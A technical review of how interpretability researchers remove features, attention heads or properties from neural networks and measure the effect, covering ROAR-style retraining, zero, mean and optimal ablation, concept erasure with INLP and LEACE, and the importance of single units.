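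The same pattern appears on ImageNet. With a random 90 per cent of pixels removed and only the output layer tuned, a ResNet-50 reached 13.0 per cent accuracy. Hooker and colleagues measured 0.5 per cent with no retraining and 63.53 per cent with full retraining, though the comparison is rough because the two groups used different trained networks and different amounts of data. The result suggests that the old hidden layers still extracted some usable information that the old output layer did not use correctly. But removing pixels still badly disrupted those hidden layers. With only 10 per cent of pixels removed, tuning the output layer gave 60.9 per cent, less than full retraining achieved with 90 per cent removed.

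### Information that survives the removal

Cai and colleagues set out to explain why ROAR had placed respected attribution methods below random deletion. If N is the full set of features, S the important ones and y the label, ROAR expects a good method to leave almost nothing behind:

I(N without S; y) ≈ 0

They consider this unrealistic because an attribution method describes what one network uses, and the data may contain much more. A network can fail to learn a useful feature during training or rely on only one of several redundant copies. Removing the features identified by a perfectly faithful explanation then leaves plenty of information in the data. The retrained network learns to use it, so the explanation scores poorly.

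They particularly emphasize what they call the sign issue. Many attribution methods give negative scores to pixels that count against a class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so the most negative pixels remain, even though they can be highly informative. In one of their examples, the remaining pixels of a handwritten 7 form a 1.

Removal can even make such pixels more informative. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a feature appears in 80 per cent of the images of class B, 40 per cent of those of class A, and no others. An image with the feature has a one-in-three chance of belonging to A. ROAR deletes the feature from B images, where it supports the label, but leaves it in A images, where it counts against the label. Every altered image that still has the feature now belongs to A, and the information the feature gives about membership of A rises from 0.04 to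 0.15 bits. Cai and colleagues give a general proof of this effect, although it uses an approximation and assumes that the shared feature is more common than the class, as it is here.

A feature with a negative score isn't necessarily bad evidence for its class. Suppose two classes have equal logits, and a feature adds 1 to the correct class's logit and 2 to the other's. The correct class's probability falls from 50 to 27 per cent, although the feature raised its logit.

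One remedy is to reverse the order of removal. KEAR (keep and retrain) preserves the highest-scoring pixels, removes the rest and trains new networks, so a good attribution method should give high accuracy. Hooker and colleagues tried this in an appendix and found that it barely distinguished between methods. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* argues that their comparison mixed signed scores with squared ones. Squaring removes the sign issue, so the mixture made ROAR look better at distinguishing between methods than it was.

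The paper also recommends reading ROAR and KEAR together. Networks trained on the highest-scoring tenth of the pixels should do better than networks trained on the lowest-scoring tenth. By the paper's figures, Integrated Gradients passes this test on all three small datasets. On STL-10, for instance, the two accuracies are 72.0 and 60.7 per cent. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, pass on MNIST but fail on the photographic datasets by 0.7 to 3.1 points.

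KAFT-C, Cai and colleagues' compromise between fixing the network and retraining it, keeps the highest-scoring pixels and fine-tunes only the output layer, or classification head. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, it is about 100 times as fast as KEAR. Freezing the hidden layers also stops the network from reorganising features it had not used before, so the result stays closer to the model under study. In this report's terms, KAFT-C is a refitted-classifier test, but it removes pixels from the input, so the frozen layers still have to process images unlike those they were trained on. Fine-tuning the output layer can only partly make up for that.

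The evidence that KAFT-C gives correct results is weaker. On the small datasets, it ranked Integrated Gradients first, as Cai and colleagues expected from theory, and they took this as support for the test. On ImageNet with SwinT, a transformer for images, Integrated Gradients did little better than random deletion. They suggested that the fault lay in Integrated Gradients, because opposing contributions had cancelled along its path. Both interpretations may be right, but these experiments can't confirm them without known correct scores.

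Rong and colleagues found that a retrained network can also score well by using the shape of the gaps, which can reveal the class because an attribution method removes different pixels from each image. For example, if the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, a good method deletes the object, and the retrained network can answer by locating the gap. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without pixel values, and its accuracy reached almost 80 per cent for one attribution method, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on full images. This leakage may well have contributed to the high accuracies in Cai and colleagues' experiments, since they also used a different mask for each image.

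Their alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), omits retraining and fills the gaps with values that are harder to recognise as replacements, a technique covered in the next section. They ranked eight attribution methods with and without retraining. When they filled the gaps with a fixed colour, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15 when the most important pixels were removed first, and 0.09 when the least important were removed first. With ROAD's filling, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.94, and ROAD took less than 1 per cent of the computing time needed with retraining. They conclude that retraining is unnecessary. This follows for ranking methods, but not for measuring how much information remains, because two tests can agree on a ranking and give very different accuracies.

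Cai and colleagues object that many attribution methods define a missing pixel by a particular baseline value, so filling removed pixels with a different value may bias the test. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) instead deletes patches without regard to the image or its class, in both training and testing, so the masks contain no information about the label.

Most ablations of hidden features avoid both the sign issue and leakage through the mask, because the researcher removes the same unit or direction for every input. Both problems occur if the researcher selects units separately for each input, for example by removing the highest-scoring ones. Redundant features leave residual information in either case.

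### Better scores with less information about the network

Song and colleagues attack ROAR from another side. In the 2026 version of their paper, they take an attribution map, blur it, and run ROAR on the result. The blurring uses neither the image nor the network, so by the data processing inequality it can't add information about the network. For an image X, a map A, its blurred version Ã, and Z for the network and the method that produced the map,

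I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Blurring an explanation should not systematically improve its ROAR score if ROAR measures how much the explanation reveals about the network. Song and colleagues tested two filters on three image collections, with nine maps and three levels of removal, for 81 comparisons per filter. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 comparisons, and a filter that replaces each value with the largest one nearby improved it in 74. The problem persisted with ROAD, where the filters improved the score in 78 and 76 comparisons, respectively. These counts show only the direction of the change, and some of the differences were small.

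The likely cause is that blurred maps remove pixels in clumps. On a collection of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random, either as scattered pixels or as one rectangle. Neither pattern depended on the network, yet accuracy after retraining was 71.0 per cent with scattered pixels removed and 28.2 per cent with a rectangle removed. A network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a bird's head from the surrounding sky. Across the unblurred maps, the smoothness of the map alone accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the level of removal.

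This may also help explain why two methods, VarGrad and a squared form of SmoothGrad, beat random deletion by a wide margin, a result Hooker and colleagues left unexplained. Both methods discard the signs of the scores, which fits Cai and colleagues' account. But squaring the scores of the basic methods brought only a small gain. Hooker and colleagues also noticed that the two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image. Song and colleagues found that ROAR is very sensitive to this difference.

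Song and colleagues also prove that an explanation can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the network. In their example, an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. Suppose one network relies on the first pixel and another, badly trained, relies on the second. For the badly trained network, a faithful map marks the second pixel as important, so ROAR deletes it. The first pixel remains, so a retrained network is always right and the faithful map gets the worst possible score. A map that marks the first pixel for every network reduces retrained accuracy to 50 per cent and gets the best possible score, although it reflects only the data.

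They advise against ranking methods by ROAR score alone and suggest also reporting how smooth the maps are. Their experiments cover only images, where neighbouring features are strongly related. A similar bias could arise in hidden layers if one method of choosing units picks whole groups of correlated units and another picks units from many groups. Removing a whole group would lower the refitted classifier's accuracy more, regardless of which units the original network used.

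### Choosing a procedure

*Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* separates two questions: which features a trained model relies on, and how much performance would suffer if a feature were unavailable. It calls the second question more relevant in practice, which is probably true for a telescope. If an observatory may stop recording some measurement, it will train a new model without it, so full retraining matches the decision it faces. An auditor of a model already in use needs the fixed-classifier test, because customers will never deal with the retrained model.

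A researcher who ablates a direction to remove a property needs to test the result with a retrained classifier, because the goal is for no classifier of the chosen kind to still be able to predict the property from the frozen features.

When the fixed classifier loses no accuracy, a refit adds little. When it loses a lot, the researcher should test both the fixed and the refitted classifier before saying that the ablation removed information. Both tests are also needed before calling a feature unimportant because a refit shows no loss, as in the example of the copied feature. ROAR takes a lot of compute, but the refit here takes very little because it only trains a new linear layer on stored activations, so compute is not a good reason to skip it.

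## How can features be removed without disturbing the classifier in other ways?

A fixed classifier can't adapt to the value that replaces a removed feature, so the choice of value affects the result. A bad choice can lower accuracy even when the feature carried no information needed for classification. Removing a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, is harder because traces of it may be spread across many units that also carry other information.

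### What to put in place of a feature

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm from replacing a component's value. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the current input. Spoofing is the effect of false information in the replacement value. This false information can make later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or give them a combination of values that no training input produced. Only deletion reflects the component's importance, so a good replacement causes as little spoofing as possible.

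Let M(x) be the network's output for input x, and let A(x) be the value of the component to be ablated. M_A(x, a) is the output for x with that component set to a and everything else computed as usual. X′ is another input, drawn at random and independently of x.

| Ablation | Output | What stays in place | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | M_A(x, 0) | Nothing from the component, not even its usual level | Zero may be far from the component's usual values |
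| Mean | M_A(x, E[A(X′)]) | The component's average level | The average may be a value the component never takes |
| Resampling | M_A(x, A(X′)) | The component's usual range of values | The value comes from another input and may contradict the other features |
| Optimal | M_A(x, a*) | The constant that disturbs the output least | Even the best constant may mislead later layers somewhat |

The optimal constant is

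a* = argminₐ E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))]

where L measures how far the ablated network's output is from the intact network's output. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss. If the replacement is random, its loss is an average over the constants it might take, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. They therefore attribute any excess over the optimal loss entirely to spoofing.

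The ablation methods can give different results. Suppose a unit is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a later layer multiplies the unit's square by some other signal. The square is always 1, so the unit gives the later layer no information. Zero and mean ablation both set the unit to 0, which removes the other signal. Resampling leaves that signal unchanged because it replaces the unit's value with +1 or −1, and optimal ablation would also choose one of these values.

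In the earlier example with the misplaced threshold, resampling reduces accuracy to 71.1 per cent, even lower than with zero ablation, because replacing the second measurement with a draw from another input adds noise to the score.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives away an apple, and the model has to name John as the recipient. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of that from zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of that from resampling and 33.0 per cent of that from mean ablation. They attribute most of the loss measured by the three older methods to spoofing.

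The comparison also included counterfactual ablation, which replaces the component's value with its value from the same sentence with different names. This keeps the replacement consistent with most of the input, but it requires carefully matched sentences, and the replacement may still reveal something about the original. Optimal ablation ranked components most similarly to counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

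Choosing the best constant is a small step towards refitting. With two classes and a linear output layer, it is equivalent to moving the threshold, so it can't help in cases like the copied feature.

### Zero and mean ablation of attention heads

Much recent work ablates attention heads, the components of a transformer that collect information from other positions in the text and add a vector to the network's running representation. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, whereas mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a head's output hardly varies, mean ablation does almost nothing, while zero ablation may do a lot of damage. That damage wouldn't show that the head encodes anything about the input, because a constant carries no information.

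The two methods should agree when the average activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested this on individual units by ablating the 1 per cent that responded most to each grammatical phenomenon. In five of the language models, where average activations were close to zero, the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

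In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that zero ablation and mean ablation gave similar results. They ablated the five heads that mattered most for school mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on word problems fell by 40.6 percentage points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, while general language scores fell by only 1 point with either method.

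The choice between mean and zero ablation mattered more for García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. They removed parts of GPT-2 small one by one, keeping only what the model needed to complete three-letter acronyms. With mean ablation, they could make the model a third smaller, leaving two attention heads, and it still answered every test case correctly. With zero ablation, accuracy collapsed once the model was more than about 20 per cent smaller. They suggest that zeros are more likely to push later components outside their normal range.

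Park and colleagues had the opposite difficulty, because mean ablation barely separated the two groups of heads they wanted to compare. Heads in the first group became active only after a model was trained on reasoning, while those in the second were active only in the base model. In a pilot test on competition math, mean ablation of five heads from either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. They thought a suitable average was hard to define because the prompts varied so much in length and content, and they used zero ablation for their main experiments.

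Zero ablation did separate the groups, but which group mattered more depended on the test. On the same competition, the score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the base heads. On another test, it fell from 26.6 to 16.6 without the reasoning heads and to 23.3 without the base heads. The separation may only reflect how far each group's usual outputs are from zero, so it isn't a good reason to prefer zero ablation. Park and colleagues treat a large drop only as evidence that the model depends on the heads under complete removal.

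A programming mistake can matter even more than the replacement value. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code for zeroing a head in GPT-2 small. A layer places its heads' outputs side by side, then mixes them by multiplying by a matrix. The code zeroed a slice after the mixing, so it removed part of every head's output. The effects it measured for the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct effects, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

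### Removing a property

To remove a property, a researcher needs to find the directions in which it affects the features. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which finds them with the repeated linear probes mentioned earlier, removing each probe's direction before fitting the next. The researcher stops when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.

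*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces mean projection, which removes a property from the features without training a probe. It subtracts the average feature vector of one class from that of the other and removes the resulting direction, so the two classes end up with the same average. A property with k values needs k − 1 projections.

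*LEACE* (2023) presents a method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure. It changes the features as little as possible, in mean squared distance, while making the class averages equal. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

W rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P keeps only the directions along which the features vary with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The method then subtracts the result from the original features.

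With two classes, we can write all three methods in a similar form. Let d be the difference between the class averages, m the overall average, and w the weights of a linear probe fitted by least squares:

- One round of INLP: x − w(w·x)/(w·w)
- Mean projection: x − d(d·x)/(d·d)
- LEACE: x − d(w·(x − m))/(w·d)

INLP uses the probe's weights both to measure the property and to choose the direction in which to change the features. LEACE also measures the property with the probe's weights, but it changes the features along the difference between the class averages. These two directions can be quite different, as in Haufe and colleagues' contrast between a classifier's weights and its activation pattern.

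In the earlier noise-cancelling pair, h₁ = y + n and h₂ = n, where y is the property and n is noise, the best probe computes h₁ − h₂. After INLP removes that direction, both features equal n + y/2, and a new probe can still predict y with 59.9 per cent accuracy. A second round of INLP removes everything left in the two features.

| Method | Features afterwards | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
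| INLP, two rounds | 0 and 0 | 9 |
| Mean projection | 0 and n | 5 |
| LEACE | n and n | 1 |

All three methods remove y completely, but they affect n very differently. Suppose a fixed layer uses n from h₁ for some other purpose. That layer would fail after INLP or mean projection, so it would seem to depend on y. After LEACE, it would work better than before.

In real networks, INLP can remove a large part of the features. *LEACE* reports that 20 rounds of INLP, aimed at part-of-speech information, removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than guessing. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions. The difference matters for amnesic probing, which uses such removals to test whether a network relies on a property.

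Haghighatkhah and colleagues traced one side effect of INLP to the number of projections. After INLP removed gender from a set of word embeddings, similarities between the embeddings had a correlation of 0.489 with human judgements of word similarity, compared with 0.373 after mean projection. Adding random projections after mean projection gave the same improvement, so the improvement was unrelated to gender.

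### What the guarantees cover

INLP doesn't guarantee that a new probe will fail after a fixed number of rounds, so researchers have to check each time. LEACE and mean projection rest on a theorem, proved in *LEACE*, that if all classes have the same average features, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant one, for any convex loss function. The converse also holds. A linear predictor's average output for a class equals its output at the class's average features. With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that average output. If the class averages coincide, this output is the same for every class, so a predictor that always gives it does at least as well.

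The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings, and a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent. A small neural network still reached 85.0 per cent, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues measured 81.6 per cent after mean projection. In the earlier example where the label depends on whether two units agree, the classes already have equal averages, so LEACE would change nothing and a nonlinear classifier could still fully recover the label.

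The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy either, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. Suppose a feature is always 0 for the "no" class, while for the "yes" class it is 1 in nine cases out of ten and −9 in the tenth. Both averages are 0. Logistic regression would learn nothing from this feature, but answering "yes" whenever it is above one half would be right 95 per cent of the time if the classes were equally common. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn of a similar weakness in mean projection, since a few outliers can pull an average away from most of its class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC when the class averages are equal.

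The guarantee holds for the dataset as a whole, but not for groups within it. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender may be unreadable across all professions but readable among nurses. This may explain a result in *LEACE*, which used BERT features of short biographies to predict people's professions. After LEACE removed gender, the accuracy of the existing profession classifier fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised a profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent but widened the gap to 0.158, apparently because the refitted classifier used traces of gender that the fixed one did not.

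### Properties that go together in the data

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that a probe may remove the wrong thing even under very favourable conditions. They assume that some features carry only the property, that others carry only the network's main task, and that the property's features are enough for a perfect linear probe. Even then, the probe may also use main-task features.

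But many probes maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. If the main-task features also help separate those examples, the probe can increase the margin by giving these features some weight. Kumar and colleagues prove that it will, although this does not improve accuracy. INLP then removes a direction that mixes the property with the main task.

Suppose one feature represents a person's profession and another represents gender, and the network's output depends only on the sign of the first. A gender probe has weights of 0.6 on profession and 0.8 on gender. After one round of INLP, the profession feature becomes

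0.64 × profession − 0.48 × gender

After the removal, two people who both had a profession value of 1, but gender values of 3 and −3, have profession values of −0.8 and 2.08. The network's output did not depend on gender before the removal, but now it does, so the two people get different answers. A researcher who saw accuracy fall might wrongly conclude that the network had been using gender all along.

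Further rounds of INLP don't undo the mixing, and enough of them can destroy all the information in the features. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments on four datasets, INLP removed more main-task information as the property became more correlated with the main task, until the main classifier was guessing.

LEACE doesn't depend on a probe's margin, but it can still change other features. If gender and profession are correlated in the data, the average man and the average woman also differ on the profession feature, so making the two averages equal requires changing that feature. A variant called SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* discusses, removes linear information about the property while preserving the covariance between the features and the task label. A simpler precaution is to estimate the removal on data in which the property and the task label are independent, if there are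 enough such examples.

### Completeness and selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring a removal's completeness, which is how thoroughly it removed the intended property, and its selectivity, which is how little it affected other properties. Both measurements use validation probes, which are trained on different data from the probes that guide the removal.

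For a property with k values, let P̂ be the validation probe's prediction after the removal and U the prediction that gives each value equal probability. The distance δ is the total variation distance, or half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Then

completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) × δ(P̂, U)

For another property, let P be the probe's prediction before the removal and P̂ its prediction afterwards:

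selectivity = 1 − δ(P̂, P)/m

where m is the largest change possible from that starting point. Suppose the probe for the removed property still gives 80 per cent to one of two values. The distance from an even split is 0.3, so completeness is 0.4. If a probe for another property moves from 90 to 70 per cent, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 0.78. Their harmonic mean, which Canby and colleagues call reliability, is 0.53. Doing nothing would be perfectly selective, so the harmonic mean is low whenever either measurement is low.

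One study tested six methods on BERT, which had to choose between singular and plural verbs in sentences such as "The boy with the keys is/are here." The target property was the number of the subject ("boy"), and the other property was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). With every method, changing the target more completely meant disturbing the other property more, and no method was reliable in every layer. Linear methods did better in later layers and nonlinear ones in early and middle layers. INLP and another method that removes the target property were far less reliable than methods that switched it between singular and plural.

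Such a change also lets us predict a more specific result, that the network will consistently choose the other form of the verb. General damage could easily lower accuracy, but it is less likely to have this effect.

Canby and colleagues don't refit their validation probes before applying them to the altered features. A high completeness score may therefore mean only that the altered features no longer suit those probes. They defend this approach by saying they want to explain an existing model, not find out what it could learn with further training. That is a fair reason not to retrain the model, but it doesn't justify reusing the old probes.

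### Random removals as a control

Random controls work for directions as well as for units. *LEACE* used a random control when removing part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. It edited the layers in order, because changing one layer alters the features in all later ones.

In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, removing random directions left the loss unchanged at 0.69 bits per byte of text. Using LEACE to remove all linear information about parts of speech raised it to 1.73. An older method that also removes all of this information raised it to 3.24, which is worse than predicting words by their frequency alone. Researchers using only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relied on parts of speech.

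These random removals took out the same number of directions but may have changed the features less. A few random directions out of thousands usually contain very little of the variation in the features, whereas the directions for a property may contain a lot. A stricter control would also match the average distance that the features move.

Position in the network also matters for attention heads. Huang selected the five GPT-2 heads with the largest effects on a copying task and tested them on new examples. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412 per head, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind matched the selected heads.

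The selected heads affected arithmetic as well as copying. The difference between their effects on the two tasks was within the range that random heads produced, so Huang didn't conclude that the selected heads were specific to copying. Accuracy wouldn't have shown the effect on arithmetic because the model already got every problem wrong, but its log-probabilities could still fall.

Other controls point to similar problems. Although removing Bair and colleagues' mathematics heads lowered accuracy on word problems far more than removing five random heads, which lowered it by only 6 points, they also found a few "universal" heads, mostly in the first two layers, whose removal damaged almost every ability. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean ablation of the selected units lowered performance by 7.88 per cent on average, compared with 5.82 per cent for random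 units, so about three quarters of the drop would probably have occurred whichever units the researchers had chosen.

### When other components compensate

Removing a feature can also have too small an effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer often compensated, which researchers call self-repair. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly silences units during training and might have made a network less sensitive to missing parts.

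Suppose one layer adds 3 to the score of the correct word and a later layer adds 1. A researcher ablates the first layer, and the later layer then adds 3 instead of 1. The score falls from 4 to 3, so the ablated layer seems to have contributed only 1. To measure its direct contribution, the researcher can record the later layer's output on the intact network and hold it at that value during the ablation. The score then falls from 4 to 1, a drop of 3. This measurement excludes any useful effect the ablated layer has through the later layer, so it is best to report both results.

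Parallel components can hide each other's importance even without self-repair. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) ablated four heads in the first layer of a small transformer, individually and together. Accuracy was 84.3 per cent before the ablation, between 59.6 and 83.1 per cent with one head removed, and 15.1 per cent with all four removed. The joint drop was almost twice the sum of the individual ones. Removing four other heads from the same layer had no effect. Heads in the same layer can't react to each other's absence, so this looks like redundancy rather than self-repair.

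Removing a property runs into a similar problem, because a later layer can turn nonlinear traces of the property back into a form that a linear classifier can read. Removing the property from every layer makes this recovery harder. Self-repair isn't a concern for the last features before the output layer, since nothing after them can compensate.

### A procedure

1. Choose a graded outcome, such as log-probability, as well as accuracy. Use separate data to select the features, fit the removal and measure the result.
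2. Check on a few inputs that the code changes the intended numbers and no others.
3. To remove a unit or head, compare mean, zero and resampling ablation, and search for the optimal constant if the results disagree. The smallest loss is the best guide to the information the classifier needed.
4. To remove a property, use LEACE on data in which the property is independent of the task label. Then train new linear and nonlinear probes on the altered features to see whether the property is still readable, and check that other properties have survived.
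5. Repeat the test with many random removals that affect the same layers and move the features equally far. Measure the effect on an unrelated task too.
6. If the output hardly changes, remove related components together and hold later layers at their original values before concluding that the network didn't use the feature.
7. If the output changes a lot, refit the output layer on the altered features as well.

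## What do networks lose when their own output layer is kept?

The simplest fixed-classifier test passes the ablated features through the network's own later layers, so it needs no probe. Researchers first ran such tests on image classifiers and disagreed about how important single units were. In later tests, they removed whole grammatical properties from a language model.

### Selective units in image networks

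A popular way to explain an image network was to look for units that respond to one kind of thing, such as dog heads or bicycle wheels. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* tested whether these units matter more than others. It gave every unit a class selectivity index,

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average activity for all the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

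The study then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this rise in loss was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, though almost all of this effect came from the early layers. Selective units were no more important in a 50-layer ImageNet network either. The selectivity index gives a low score to units that carry a little information about many classes. Mutual information would pick out such units, but it also predicted the rise in loss poorly. The study suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that explanations based on them may mislead.

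Replacing units' outputs with zeros did less damage than replacing them with averages in this study's CIFAR-10 networks, although the discussion of spoofing might suggest the opposite. This is probably because these units pass through a function (ReLU) that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. Later layers therefore often receive zeros, whereas a selective unit is rarely at its average. The comparison also replaced many maps together, and no photograph would put them all at their averages at once.

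The same study found that the damage depends on the solution a network learned. As more units were ablated in random order, networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks with varied training settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. Dropout protected the memorising networks only until the share of ablated units exceeded the share dropped in training. This matched the study's prediction that such a network would store just enough copies of its information to survive dropout.

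### Damage to single classes

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* argued in response that overall accuracy hides most of the damage. Its main example was AlexNet, an early image network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. Ablating one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Ablating a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Overall accuracy is an average over 365 equally common classes, so a 50-point loss on one class lowers it by only 0.14 points.

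With 365 classes and only 200 test images per class, the worst-hit class will show some drop in accuracy by chance. As a control, the study rotated the layer's activations at random, ablated one of the resulting directions, and rotated the activations back. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy from ablating these random directions than from ablating real units. In another test, the study repeatedly removed the unit whose absence most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units barely changed it.

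Removing a more selective unit did more damage to its worst-hit class but no more damage overall, so the two studies' measurements are compatible. Selectivity is still an unreliable guide to which class will suffer most. A simple classifier given each unit's selectivity for all 365 classes correctly predicted the worst-hit class for only 38 per cent of units in networks it was not trained on, though this is far better than guessing.

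Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units, because the later layers learned their weights with those units present. They instead added a penalty on average selectivity to the training loss. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, this could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by about 2 points. A trained network may therefore depend heavily on its selective units even though the task can be solved almost as well without them.

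*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applies the same test to learned directions. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned set. Sharma trained one with 8,192 latents on an aircraft classifier with 92.2 per cent accuracy, then set one latent to zero, reconstructed the activations from the rest, and passed them to the classifier's own output layer. Because reconstruction itself changes the activations slightly, Sharma also ran one baseline with no latent removed and another with a random latent removed. Sharma concluded that several latents often share the information behind a prediction, in which case removing one of them understates its importance.

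### Retraining after the damage

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* began with a network for handwritten digits that had only 20 units in its first hidden layer. Ablating one unit lowered accuracy from 94.6 per cent by 44.5 percentage points, while four others had little effect. Another ablation lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

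The study also ablated units in pairs. For one pair, the network still recognised more than half of the images of a 6 after losing either unit, but not after losing both. The study took this as a sign of redundancy, which it may be, but units that encode different information can produce the same result. Suppose the score for 6 is 3 points above the next-highest score, and two units each contribute 2 of its points by detecting different pen strokes. Removing either unit leaves 6 ahead by 1 point, but removing both puts it 1 point behind.

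The larger experiment applied the recovery training mentioned earlier to VGG-19, an ImageNet network with 16 layers of filters. With a quarter of one layer's filters silenced, one pass through the 1.2 million training images brought top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class was among the network's five highest-ranked classes) to within 1 point of its original value. After repeated rounds had silenced about 80 per cent of a layer's filters, accuracy still returned to within 4 points of the original.

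Both the surviving filters and the later layers could learn new weights, so the recovery shows that a modified network can work without the missing filters. The recovery is weak evidence that the original network already held copies of them.

In a follow-up, *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) looked for surviving information without retraining. They silenced a random half of the units in a layer, repeating this with 100 selections for each layer. When they did this to the first layer of a network for handwritten Japanese characters, one class lost 30.9 points and another only 0.4. They then drew two-dimensional maps of the activations and checked whether each image's six nearest neighbours belonged to its own class. In the later hidden layers, the classes remained about as separate as before. The misclassified images became mixed with other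 classes only in the output layer. This suggests that much of the information survived but the output layer no longer used it correctly. However, a two-dimensional map can distort distances, and refitting the output layer would be a better test.

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) reached a different result after retraining. They use "neuron" to mean a single connection weight, though an ordinary unit has many. They sorted each network's weights by absolute size and divided them into ten equal groups. At most, about a quarter of the weights in the largest tenth were also in the tenth that did the most damage when ablated one by one, compared with the tenth expected by chance.

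But as a group, the largest weights mattered a lot. Adding a small constant to all of them lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45.2 points, compared with 6.3 points for the same change to a random tenth. The researchers then set each tenth of the weights to zero in turn, held it there, and retrained the other weights for 20 passes. The networks recovered unless the tenth removed was the one with the largest weights. In that case, two ResNets stayed at about 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, although the paper's abstract gives a smaller lasting loss of 10 to 20 per cent. The lasting damage came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1 per cent of weights.

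Chen, Yin and colleagues warn that removing the largest weights may leave the network with too little capacity. The number of missing weights can't fully explain the low score, since every group was the same size. A score of 10 per cent is also suspiciously low, because even a network with random starting weights normally scores higher after 20 passes of training.

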